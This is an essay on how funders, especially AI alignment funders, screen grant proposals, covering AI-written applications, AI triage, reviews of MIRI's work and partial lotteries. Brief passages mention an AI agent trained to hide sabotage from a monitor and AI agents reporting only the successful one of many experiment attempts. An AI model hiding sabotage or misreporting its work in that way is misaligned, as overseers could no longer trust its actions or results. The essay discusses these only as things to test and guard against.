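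On 16 April 2026, the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, added a year to each of its existing waiting periods before rejected applicants can reapply. Its 91 panels coped well with 50 to 150 applications each, but some now receive more than 250, its president wrote in the *Letter to the research community about ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026). Panels can grow only so large and discuss only so many proposals in a week. The council had already asked people to apply only when their ideas were mature, with limited success.

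More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter against the European Research Council's stricter resubmission rules, according to The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules*. Critics said the rules would discourage bold ideas. On 29 April the council restored the old waiting periods for four of its main grant types but kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of researchers. It left the rules for 2028 open, according to its *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication* (2026).

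The old rules still bar anyone who got the lowest grade, C, in the first stage of the 2025 or 2026 competition from applying for the main grants in 2027, as well as anyone who got a B in 2026. Such rules reduce the number of applications, but reviewers disagree so often that the rules exclude some people who were merely unlucky. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger doubts that panels can tell mature proposals from immature ones at all.

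A long wait before reapplying would be especially damaging in early alignment theory, where an idea can change a lot in a few months. Several of the people Harms funded had sent in early proposals, been quietly rejected and come back with much better ideas. A one-year ban would have kept them out of that round.

### Banning and detecting AI text

NIH also refuses applications if AI has "substantially developed" them or any of their sections. It plans to use detection software, and if it finds AI-written text after making an award, it may start a misconduct inquiry, withhold money or end the grant. Enforcement depends partly on applicants' honesty. For example, the University of California, San Francisco requires its researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

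Rees thinks bans are unenforceable and that detectors produce a huge number of false positives. If 500 of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had written their own applications, even a detector with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag ten of them.

Lists of telltale words are a particularly unstable basis for policy. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) tracked 68 words and phrases typical of AI across 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, they became 52% more common at NSF, 27% more common at NIH and 54% more common at UKRI. They have since become much rarer at NSF and UKRI, which may be because researchers are using AI less, newer models write differently, or people have learned which words to delete. At NIH, the words were still becoming more common in 2026. This is only weak evidence that NIH's ban is ineffective, because many of those grants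 were probably applied for before it.

Commercial detectors don't rely on a fixed list of words, but they still need updating as new models appear and people try to evade them. Even a perfect detector would establish only who wrote the text. A funder who judges ideas by a detector's score will turn away some good researchers and accept some bad ideas that people wrote up themselves.

### Less text and more conversation

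If AI makes prose easy to produce, a funder can ask for less of it. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026 to connect applicants with several funders, has only four required sections on its form: the work, what the applicant would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. A short form gives reviewers less padding to read, but AI can fill it in even faster than a long one, and reviewers have less material in which to spot problems.

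Rees and Wilsdon would give more weight to the researchers' track record, team and other work, and less to the proposal. A record from before the call opened is hard to fake. However, judging applicants this way favours people who have already had money and good jobs, a risk that the Research on Research Institute acknowledges. Harms shares this worry about relying on reputation, and looks for relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. An old blog post or an abandoned proof could be enough evidence of that interest, even without academic publications.

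Interviews show more directly whether applicants understand their own proposals. In a healthcare research call, the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, gives each shortlisted applicant 25 minutes with a committee of 8 to 12 experts. The applicant summarises the project for 10 minutes and then answers questions. The committee discusses and scores the proposal for another 10 to 15 minutes.

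With ten experts, that takes about six hours of expert time per applicant. Interviewing the 101 people on the Alignment Project's shortlist this way would take about 630 hours, and interviewing all 800 applicants would take 5,000. Two interviewers who spent half an hour with each shortlisted person would need only 101 hours in total. Harms held video calls with only the few finalists who still seemed uncertain after the main screening.

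Interviews favor confident speakers, and an applicant who used AI to write good English may struggle in a live conversation. A funder could reduce this problem by sending the main questions in advance and asking follow-ups during the call. Applicants might use AI to answer the main questions, but they would have to understand those answers to handle the follow-ups. Someone could still secretly use AI during a video call, so an interview is good evidence of understanding but not proof.

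### Letting AI sort the applications

Interviews only help applicants who reach them, and someone still has to screen the initial applications. The "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI for this in its main biomedical programme. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas et al., 2024) describes a pilot of an algorithm meant to detect immature proposals before they reach peer reviewers. In 2025 the foundation's algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. People then quickly check the AI's choices for mistakes.

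The foundation trained its model on successful applications from earlier years, so it could give a good proposal a low rating just for looking nothing like them. A quick check may not catch the mistake if the idea takes an hour to understand. Alignment funders also have far fewer past winners to train a model on, and nobody knows yet which of their pre-paradigmatic grants were good.

A general-purpose language model can instead score proposals from written criteria. In September 2026, Thelwall and colleagues published a test on 2,267 British proposals in engineering, physical sciences and social sciences. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results. These averages had a mean correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. The correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19, a little below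 the 0.24 between two human reviewers. The correlation with members of the final panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between two panel members.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 allows a rough estimate of how many shortlist-worthy proposals AI triage would reject. If the Alignment Project had used such scores to reject the bottom fifth of its 800 applications unread, it would have saved 160 hours of reading but lost about 10 of the 101 proposals that reviewers would have shortlisted. Rejecting a fifth at random would have lost about 20. A funder looking for a few exceptional ideas still might not want to lose a tenth of its shortlist to save four weeks of one person's time.

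Thelwall and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because the proposals were confidential and the models had to run in a secure system without internet access. The models were also given only two sections of each application. Today's best models would probably do better, especially with the full text. But the test measured agreement with reviewers, so a model would have scored lower for recognising a brilliant idea that the reviewers had all missed. The researchers suggest that AI could replace one of several reviewers, or even be used where a funder would otherwise draw lots.

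Lightcone Commons gives AI tools to the evaluators who recommend grants to the funders, and lets them decide how to use the tools. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, writes in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) that every application comes with topic tags, several staff ratings of one to five stars, and a score from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Evaluators also get a generous budget for running language models and can build their own review process.

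This leaves the judgement to people with different views, and an evaluator who doesn't mind AI-written prose can ignore the Pangram score. But evaluators don't have to read every application, so they might all skip one with a few low star ratings and a high Pangram score. One commenter asked Habryka whether the staff's ratings would much influence where the money went. A funder could limit that influence by hiding the ratings on a random sample of applications and making sure someone reads those applications.

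After reading every application, Harms used AI as a second reader. Separate copies of Anthropic's Claude assessed 93 of the applications, using an early draft of Harms's own guidelines. They gave the same rating as Harms 73% of the time, but a rule that rejected everyone would have done about as well, because Harms had rated about 75% of the applications "not promising". The disagreements were more useful. After looking again, Harms adopted Claude's view on about 13% of the applications, becoming less favourable to 9% and more favourable to 4%, or about four applicants who might otherwise have had no second chance. The exercise took around 13 hours, and Harms spent much of that time on other work.

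Rees warns that if AI writes the proposals and similar AI reviews them, funders may end up measuring how well the writer imitates what they rewarded before. Two applications in Harms's round may be examples. They came from established academics, sounded heavily AI-written, and cited Harms's work in a way that Harms found superficial. Claude rated the citations as genuine and both applicants as promising, even after Harms had tried to make it less charitable, and Harms overruled it.

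## Judging an unconventional proposal from outside the field

Reviewers may not know how to judge a proposal even when the applicant wrote all of it, understands it thoroughly and has not been misled by AI flattery. The idea may come from a discipline that none of the reviewers knows, or from no discipline at all. Some funders invite such proposals, as the Alignment Project did when it backed economists and physicists, so they need a way to judge them.

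### Does review penalise unfamiliar ideas?

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a grant competition at a research university, so that reviewers could not end up with the proposals they already liked. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own expertise, though Wang reports this second result the other way round. A funder who sends a physicist's proposal to another physicist may therefore get a low score, either because the second physicist can see real flaws or because experts are harsher on work in their own field.

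Wang cites other studies that suggest evaluators are conservative. Lane and colleagues (2022) found that when a group evaluates something, negative information from one reviewer carries disproportionate weight. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), NIH appears to penalise investigators who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. Guthrie and colleagues (2018) reviewed 105 studies and concluded that bias against innovative work was the clearest documented effect of grant peer review.

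The penalty for changing direction is worrying for alignment funders because it would count against outsiders who move into alignment, the people an interdisciplinary call tries to attract. The penalty may be fair, though, since newcomers to a subject are more likely to repeat old mistakes.

Journals seem to treat novelty better than grant panels do. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that, at 49 journals, manuscripts citing unusual combinations of sources were, if anything, more likely to be accepted. Wang notes that reviewers also disagreed about as much over novel manuscripts as over ordinary ones. One possible reason for the difference is that journal reviewers can check a finished result, whereas a grant panel has to judge work that hasn't been done yet. This measure of novelty would pick up an economist who cites machine learning papers, but not a self-taught theorist who cites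 hardly anyone.

Reviewers may object less to novelty than to the uncertainty that usually comes with it. Franzoni and Stephan (2023) argue that reviewers treat uncertainty as a defect. In an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), 605 experienced reviewers read mock review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described riskier projects. If uncertainty is the problem, a funder can help an outsider by clearing up any that comes from unfamiliar language or a missing explanation, though the rest is inherent in the idea.

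### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI, a nonprofit outside academia, had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when very few others were. Its research often didn't fit any established subfield.

Most of the work under review was about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what someone already knows but would take too long to work out. One reviewer gave the example of an extremely distant digit of π. Nobody knows whether it is a 7, so a probability of about one in ten seems sensible, but standard probability theory requires zero or one because the digit is already fixed. MIRI wanted rules that would allow probabilities like one in ten. It expected any advanced AI to face this kind of problem, and doubted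 that people could make such a system safe without understanding how it reasoned.

MIRI picked five of its best recent results. Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to judge how novel and difficult the work was, and asked its own technical advisers whether it would make AI safer. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

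Two of the outside reviewers read the same paper, about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records how differently they saw it:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work on the problem | Listed nine related works, some of which already allowed unlimited delays | Knew of no other paper on unlimited delays |
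| Effort needed to get the results | A couple of weeks for a postdoc or junior professor, and a month or two to write a correct proof | A day or two for a competent graduate student |
| The proofs | Important gaps, probably fixable | Not convinced that all the arguments were correct |
| Future promise | Would take much more work to tell | Unlikely to lead to significant work |

Neither reviewer was impressed, but they disagreed about whether anyone had studied the problem before. A funder who had asked only the second reviewer would have thought the paper was easy but original.

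Another paper, on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs, did much better. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. They still rated it less promising than usual for safety, because they expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

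Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on an agenda with little potential to reduce risk compared with the alternatives. It estimated that a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce roughly as much in one to three years. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the strongest AI systems all use deep learning, so the advisers were considering the right scenario.

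The funder still gave MIRI $500,000. It doubted its own assessment because so few people were clearly qualified to make one, and Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also valued MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem and wanted a variety of approaches in the field. Part of the money was a thank-you for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

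### When a bad review is weak evidence

Before the reviews came in, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, recorded an 8% chance of a good outside review for the paper on delays and a 10% chance for the theorem-proving paper. The first did not get a good review, but the second got a very favourable one. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

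According to Soares, some objections came from misreadings. The first reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a simple standard algorithm, and Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show that this algorithm fails. He agreed that neither of that year's two logical-uncertainty papers was very interesting alone. MIRI was interested because the obvious methods in the two papers clashed, and attempts to reconcile them had led to a more general result called logical induction. A reviewer reading one paper at a time could hardly have seen this. MIRI (2016) accepted most of the criticisms as reasonable but remained more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

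MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the funder could learn very little from the bad reviews. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of good work of this kind and 90% of poor work, and the funder starts out thinking there is a 20% chance the work is good. One unimpressed reviewer should lower that estimate only to 18%, while one enthusiastic reviewer should raise it to 33%.

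Any applicant can predict that their work will get bad reviews regardless of its quality, and so excuse those reviews in advance. The funder should therefore ask what evidence would count against the work. Soares hoped that people could judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more objectively once it had a track record of solving problems or failing to, but building that record takes years.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The first was a very positive review of logical induction in 2017 by a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, whom the field and at least one of the funder's close advisers considered outstanding. The second was that the funder had since made more grants in the area, so a large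 one would look less like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

This was fairly close to a golden ticket, except that staff made the decision and the reviewer had no vote. It was reasonable if such a reviewer was much more likely to be enthusiastic about good work than about poor work. But a funder has to be careful about how it finds an enthusiast. If each of 12 reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre idea, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. It is safer to decide how many reviewers to ask before asking the first.

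### What MIRI said later

After its work on logical induction, MIRI put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. It began this work in 2017 (MIRI 2024) and kept most of it private. Open Philanthropy's grant, which a glowing review of one piece of theory had helped secure, was for general support, so it also helped pay for research that the reviewer had probably never seen. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years, and its view of the pros and cons was much the same as before.

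In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the newer project had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The professors had reviewed different research, so his statement doesn't show that MIRI had come round to their view. MIRI was still publishing theory in 2020, including a paper in a logic journal that appears to be a revised version of a draft that had got very mixed reviews in 2016.

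By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it was concentrating on policy and public communication. That judgement is about speed and applies equally to the approaches the reviewers had preferred. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee gave a more favourable personal opinion of the early theory, calling the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Neither the employee nor the advisers who preferred other approaches were neutral judges.

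### A procedure for strange proposals

Few funders can spend 100 hours on one applicant, but a shorter procedure can check most of the same things. In a hypothetical example, an immunologist proposes an "immune system" for AI agents, software that learns what an agent normally does and reacts to anything foreign.

The grantmaker begins by restating the claim in the field's terms and asking the applicant to correct it. For example, the grantmaker might write that a detector trained on an agent's ordinary behaviour will flag harmful behaviour that nobody has described to it. An alignment researcher can then recognise this as a kind of anomaly detection, which has a large literature. The applicant's correction is important because even careful readers can misstate a claim. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers wrote that MIRI expected robust reasoning to resemble logical proof, and Soares replied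 that MIRI used logic mainly because the mathematical tools already existed.

Next, the grantmaker looks for the assumption the proposal depends on. The immunologist assumes that harmful behaviour looks unusual even when the AI is trying to hide it. Soares traced most of the disagreement about MIRI's work to two assumptions. One was that aligning a smarter-than-human system is very hard without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and the other was that basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. Someone who rejects either assumption has much less reason to fund the theorems, however good they are.

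The applicant should then name the smallest result that could refute the assumption. The immunologist could compare the new detector with an existing monitor on an agent trained to hide sabotage, with both set to the same false-alarm rate. If the detector catches no more sabotage than the monitor, that would count against the proposal.

Theorists can often offer a worked example instead of an experiment. One of MIRI's reviewers wanted natural cases where its method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the paper was weaker without them and supplied one in his reply. If a theory is too undeveloped for a worked example, the grantmaker can ask what would make the applicant give up on the idea after six months.

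Two reviewers are enough at this stage if they answer different questions. Another immunologist can judge whether the applicant has the biology right, including the fact that real immune systems sometimes attack healthy tissue. An alignment researcher can judge whether the proposed test is fair and whether someone has already run it. Each should also write down how their verdict is most likely to be wrong. Open Philanthropy's review form included a similar question, and one adviser answered that they had very possibly misunderstood the result.

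After sending in their scores, both reviewers talk to the applicant live. Scoring first keeps a colleague's doubts from lowering a favourable reviewer's score, which matters if negative information carries as much weight as Lane and colleagues found. The conversation can quickly settle misunderstandings like the one over MIRI's choice of algorithm. It also lets a reviewer change the problem slightly, for example by supposing that the AI knows how the detector works, and see how the applicant responds.

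If the idea survives scrutiny, the funder can pay for a short first stage. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $14,125 to a pseudonymous applicant for three months' work on a tool for seeing what the parts of a neural network do. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report that Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, found the approach somewhat speculative but interesting enough to fund, and to renew if the results showed promise. The funder and applicant should agree at the start on which results would count as promising, because almost any three months of work will produce something that looks encouraging.

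The procedure takes about 13 person-hours per proposal: four for the grantmaker to prepare, three for each reviewer, and a one-hour call with all of them. That is too long to spend on every application but manageable for the few dozen that pass a first screen.

### What a pilot result proves now

A good pilot result used to be evidence both that the idea had passed a test and that the applicant could do research. It is now much weaker evidence about the applicant, because AI agents can do many small research tasks. An immunologist who has never written a program can ask an agent to build a detector, run a comparison and draw the graphs. This is mostly good for outsiders, who no longer need a machine learning laboratory to test an idea.

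The result may also be weaker evidence for the idea, because an agent can try many versions and report the one that worked. If a useless detector has a 5% chance of looking good in any one test, 20 independent versions have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent success. The applicant may not even know how many versions the agent tried.

A funder can deal with this by choosing the test in advance and keeping part of it hidden, such as which agent the detector will be tested on. It can also ask for a record of every attempt. Repeating the experiment has also become easier, because the alignment reviewer can have another AI agent rebuild the detector from the written description. If the rebuilt version fails, either the description left something out or the first success was luck, and the funder should know about either problem before making a larger grant.

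Difficulty is also a much weaker sign of quality than it used to be. Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to get similar results, but a difficult proof may now show mainly that the applicant has access to a good AI model.

Difficulty was a doubtful measure even in 2016. In comments attached to Soares's reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, predicted that the techniques people eventually use in safe AI would have very simple cores. He expected reviewers who had not spent years on the problem to think they could have come up with these techniques themselves.

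A grantmaker can still learn from the applicant's choices. An AI agent can run any experiment it is given, but an applicant who picks the test most likely to disprove their own theory, and then explains a disappointing result without excuses, has shown some of the judgement that a longer grant would require. Because agents can also suggest good tests, the grantmaker should ask about those choices in the live conversation.

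### How many of the survivors deserve funding?

When good proposals are rare, even a good screen lets through many poor ones. Suppose 2% of unsolicited proposals merit funding, and a screen passes 70% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would pass 14 of the 20 good ones and 49 of the 980 others, so only 22% of the 63 that pass would merit funding.

In general, if *b* is the share of good proposals, *s* the chance that a good one passes and *f* the chance that a poor one does, the share of survivors that merit funding is

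*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result is very sensitive to *b*. If AI drafting doubled the number of proposals without adding any good ones, *b* would fall to 1% and the share of survivors that are good would fall to about 12%, even though the screen was as accurate as before.

A second check helps enormously if it is independent of the first. A good proposal is 14 times as likely as a poor one to pass this screen (70% against 5%), so each independent check multiplies the odds that a survivor is good by 14. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 2 to 7 after one check and reach 4 to 1 after two. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 proposals under different rules:

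| Rule | Good ones accepted | Poor ones accepted | Share that merit funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one check | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Pass two independent checks | 9.8 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Pass two checks that share mistakes | 9.8 | 24.5 | 29% |
| Pass either of two independent checks | 18.2 | 95.6 | 16% |

In the third row, the second check passes half of the poor proposals that the first check passed. This could easily happen if both reviewers belong to the same school of thought, or if the second reviewer has read the first one's comments.

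The second check also rejects about four of the 14 good proposals that passed the first. If poor projects do neither good nor harm, and a good project is worth more than about 12 times its cost, a funder with plenty of money does better to skip the second check and fund all 63 proposals that passed the first. A funder whose budget covers only a dozen grants does better to use the second check.

A short pilot can serve as the second check. Suppose a pilot costs $20,000 and a full grant $200,000. Giving full grants to all 63 survivors would cost $12.6 million, or $900,000 for each good project. Piloting all 63 and giving full grants only to those that pass would cost about $3.7 million, or $380,000 for each good project, if the pilot is as accurate as the original screen. But if AI agents make it so easy to produce a successful pilot that 30% of the poor projects pass, the cost rises to about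 $630,000 for each good project, and only 40% of the full grants go to good projects. A funder can therefore justify spending quite a lot to make its pilots harder for poor projects to pass.

### Programmes built for outsiders

Funders can also try to improve proposals before anyone judges them. The PIBBSS fellowship pairs people from other disciplines with a mentor for a summer of alignment research. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $305,000 towards its first programme, which was to last 10 to 12 weeks. Mentors in AI safety would choose the projects, such as exploring connections between evolution and AI safety.

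Bergal and colleagues report that the fund based its decision mainly on the strength of the mentors who wanted to take part. The mentors would judge each project, so the fund didn't have to. Like the Alignment Project's research sponsors, mentors can also help newcomers put their ideas in the field's terms. But mentors may prefer projects close to their own thinking, so the fellows bring unfamiliar knowledge but may still pursue a familiar research agenda.

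Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, worried that fellows with little background in AI safety might not stay in the field afterwards. The fund made the grant partly to find out. Staying is only a rough measure of success, since a fellow may contribute a useful idea before returning to biology, or may stay but only adopt the mentor's ideas.

Refine, an incubator that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, aimed for more unusual research. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, wanted to help people find and try out new conceptual approaches instead of joining existing ones. That makes selection harder, because the organisers have to recognise someone who might have a good idea before the idea exists. The results are also harder to assess, because few people are qualified to judge an approach that resembles nothing else in the field.

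The fairest test of either kind of programme would compare the people it accepted with those it narrowly turned down. Two years later, an evaluator could count how many in each group were working on alignment, then show their best work to reviewers who didn't know who had taken part. With cohorts of a dozen or two, an evaluator could detect only a large difference from a single year's data, so organisers would have to keep the same records for several rounds.

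## Choosing by partial lottery

Even after careful screening, a funder may have more good proposals than it can fund, and reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which of these is best. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes guarantee funding for the strongest, and the funder chooses among the rest at random.

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, made the best-known case for a partial lottery. They had just helped show how little NIH's scores predict among its better grants, and they concluded that NIH already ran a lottery "without the benefits of being random". They proposed that reviewers only sort applications into those worth funding and those not, and that a computer then pick at random from the first group. If there was money for 10% of applications, the draw would include the best 20% to 30%.

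Supporters thought a partial lottery would be cheaper, because panels would no longer meet to argue over rankings. They thought it would be fairer, because an applicant's sex, race, seniority or friends could not affect the draw. They also expected it to be less conservative. When only one application in ten succeeds, a single negative review is often enough to sink a proposal, so applicants and reviewers play safe. In *Mavericks and Lotteries*, Avin (2018) found that several academic fields had independently proposed the idea, and that some of their arguments compete in ways that require more data.

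Each of these benefits depends on how applications are screened before the draw. A draw saves little money if reviewers still read every application closely. It also can't undo bias in the screening or help a strange idea that reviewers screened out.

Some critics doubt that applicants would take a lottery seriously. According to *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent*, the most convincing objection is that they would develop their ideas less thoroughly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust, which matters more to a government funder than to a private donor.

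### Four ways to hold a draw

The simplest design gives every proposal above a threshold the same chance of funding. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used it since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. In the scheme's early years, three panel members voted on whether each anonymous application was potentially transformative and viable. Two yes votes put it in the draw, which staff ran with the random number function in Excel.

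The Swiss National Science Foundation limits chance to close cases. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a model of scores like the one used earlier to estimate reliability, with an added term for each reviewer's usual strictness. From all the scores together, it estimates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. The expected rank of proposal *i* is then

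*ER*ᵢ = 1 + Σ Pr(*θ*ᵢ ≤ *θ*ₖ),

where *θ* is a proposal's true quality and the sum runs over all its rivals *k*. A proposal that is certain to beat every rival has an expected rank of 1. One with an even chance against each of ten rivals has an expected rank of 6.

The model also gives a range that has a 50% probability of containing each proposal's true rank. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among those whose range includes it.

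Heyard and colleagues tried this on a 2020 round of fellowships for young researchers. No draw was needed in biology, the humanities or the social sciences. The medical panel could fund seven proposals, and the method picked five outright and left two places to a draw among four. The science and engineering panel could fund six, and the method picked four outright and again left two places to a draw among four. Chance would therefore have settled only 4 of the 32 fellowships. That number depends heavily on the 50% range. A wider range would have left more to chance, but the foundation chose 50% for political reasons, to keep the draws small.

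Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) criticised both designs in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. They objected that a draw above a threshold can fund a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one. Their objection to the Swiss method is that a funder who fully trusts a statistical model of its scores cannot raise the expected quality of its grants by drawing lots, because some fixed choice is always at least as good.

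Their own method, MERIT, assumes much less. It needs only a range for each proposal, such as its lowest to highest score. The funder treats one proposal as better than another if its range lies entirely above the other's; otherwise the order is unknown. MERIT sets each proposal's chance of a grant to maximise the number of truly best proposals the funder can expect to pick under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow. It also ensures that no proposal is funded while one whose range lies entirely above its own is rejected.

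The newest design deals with sudden jumps. In most draws, a tiny change in one score can move a proposal from certain rejection into the lottery. In Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, the chance of a grant rises in a straight line with the score:

*p*ᵢ = *w* × *u*ᵢ + *b*, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

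Here *u*ᵢ is the proposal's average score, and *w*, which the funder chooses, is how steeply the chances of funding rise with that score. The constant *b* makes the chances add up to the number of grants.

Suppose five proposals have passed a threshold of 50 points and there is money for two. The table shows each proposal's chance of being funded under three designs. The Swiss-style column uses the average of the two reviewers' scores as the estimate of quality and the scores themselves as the range. The smooth lottery raises a proposal's chance by four percentage points for each extra point it scores.

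| Proposal | Two reviewers' scores | Average | Threshold draw | Swiss-style draw | Smooth lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 92 | 90 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 70, 80 | 75 | 40% | 33% | 45% |
| C | 66, 78 | 72 | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| D | 60, 78 | 69 | 40% | 33% | 21% |
| E | 50, 56 | 53 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold draw has a 30% chance of funding E and not A, although both reviewers thought A was far better. The Swiss-style draw funds A and picks the second grant at random from B, C and D, whose ranges all include the funding line of 75. In this example, MERIT gives each proposal the same chance as the Swiss-style draw.

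If D's more favourable reviewer had given 74 instead of 78, D's range would no longer reach 75, so its chance in the Swiss-style draw would fall from 33% to zero. In the smooth lottery, its chance would fall from 21% to 16%. MERIT would keep D at 33%, but would cut its chance to zero if the higher score fell below 70, the bottom of B's range. Using real reviews from the Swiss foundation and two machine learning conferences, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs.

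They recommend MERIT for a funder who distrusts the numbers, and the smooth lottery for one who wants to limit any single reviewer's influence. An alignment funder may well distrust the numbers, but MERIT has a weakness when reviewers belong to opposing schools of thought. If one school gives a proposal 20 and the other gives it 90, its range overlaps with almost every other proposal's. With many such proposals, MERIT would come close to a pure lottery.

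### What a draw costs in quality

If scores contain any information, as they did even for the rejected conference papers that Wang studied, a funder gives up some expected quality by drawing lots instead of taking the top of the list. The loss may be small, and it shrinks as scores become less predictive. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2 with later results, roughly what the NIH data imply after correcting for restricted range. Funding the top 10% would then give results 0.35 standard deviations above the average of all applicants, compared with 0.28 for a draw among the top 20% and 0.23 for a draw among the top 30%. A funder hoping for one enormous success might still not want to give up even a small advantage.

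### Who applies, and at what cost

The main trials have used quite different draws:

| Scheme | Largest grant | What enters the draw |
|---|---|---|
| British Academy Small Research Grants | £10,000 | About 60% of applications, after a quality check |
| New Zealand Explorer Grants | NZ$150,000 | 22% of applications from 2013 to 2019, after a panel vote |
| Volkswagen Foundation "Experiment!" | €120,000 | All eligible shortlisted proposals, including the jury's choices |
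| German "Freiraum" teaching grants | €400,000 | Nearly all short expressions of interest, before any review |

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began its trial in 2022 and has extended it to 2028. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70%, and the share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%. Their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Black and Black British researchers' share rose from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards.

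Each group's share of awards was one or two percentage points below its share of applications before the change, and it still is. The awards became more diverse mainly because the applicants did, and there is little sign that the draw treated these applicants better than reviewers had. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships to allow for wider trends. They attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This may be the most useful result from any of the trials for an alignment funder trying to reach outsiders, because people who assume a panel will prefer someone more famous may apply if they know that chance plays a part.

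Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that after the Volkswagen Foundation introduced a draw for its "Experiment!" grants in 2017, women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four, matching their share of applicants. The foundation's evaluators attributed the rise to age, saying that early-career researchers, a larger share of whom are women, did better in the draw than they had with the jury.

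Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) reviewed a partly random scheme and found it hard to tell whether the scheme was more or less biased than earlier ones. NERC (2025) reports that awards in both the old and the new schemes were biased against some groups, including disabled applicants.

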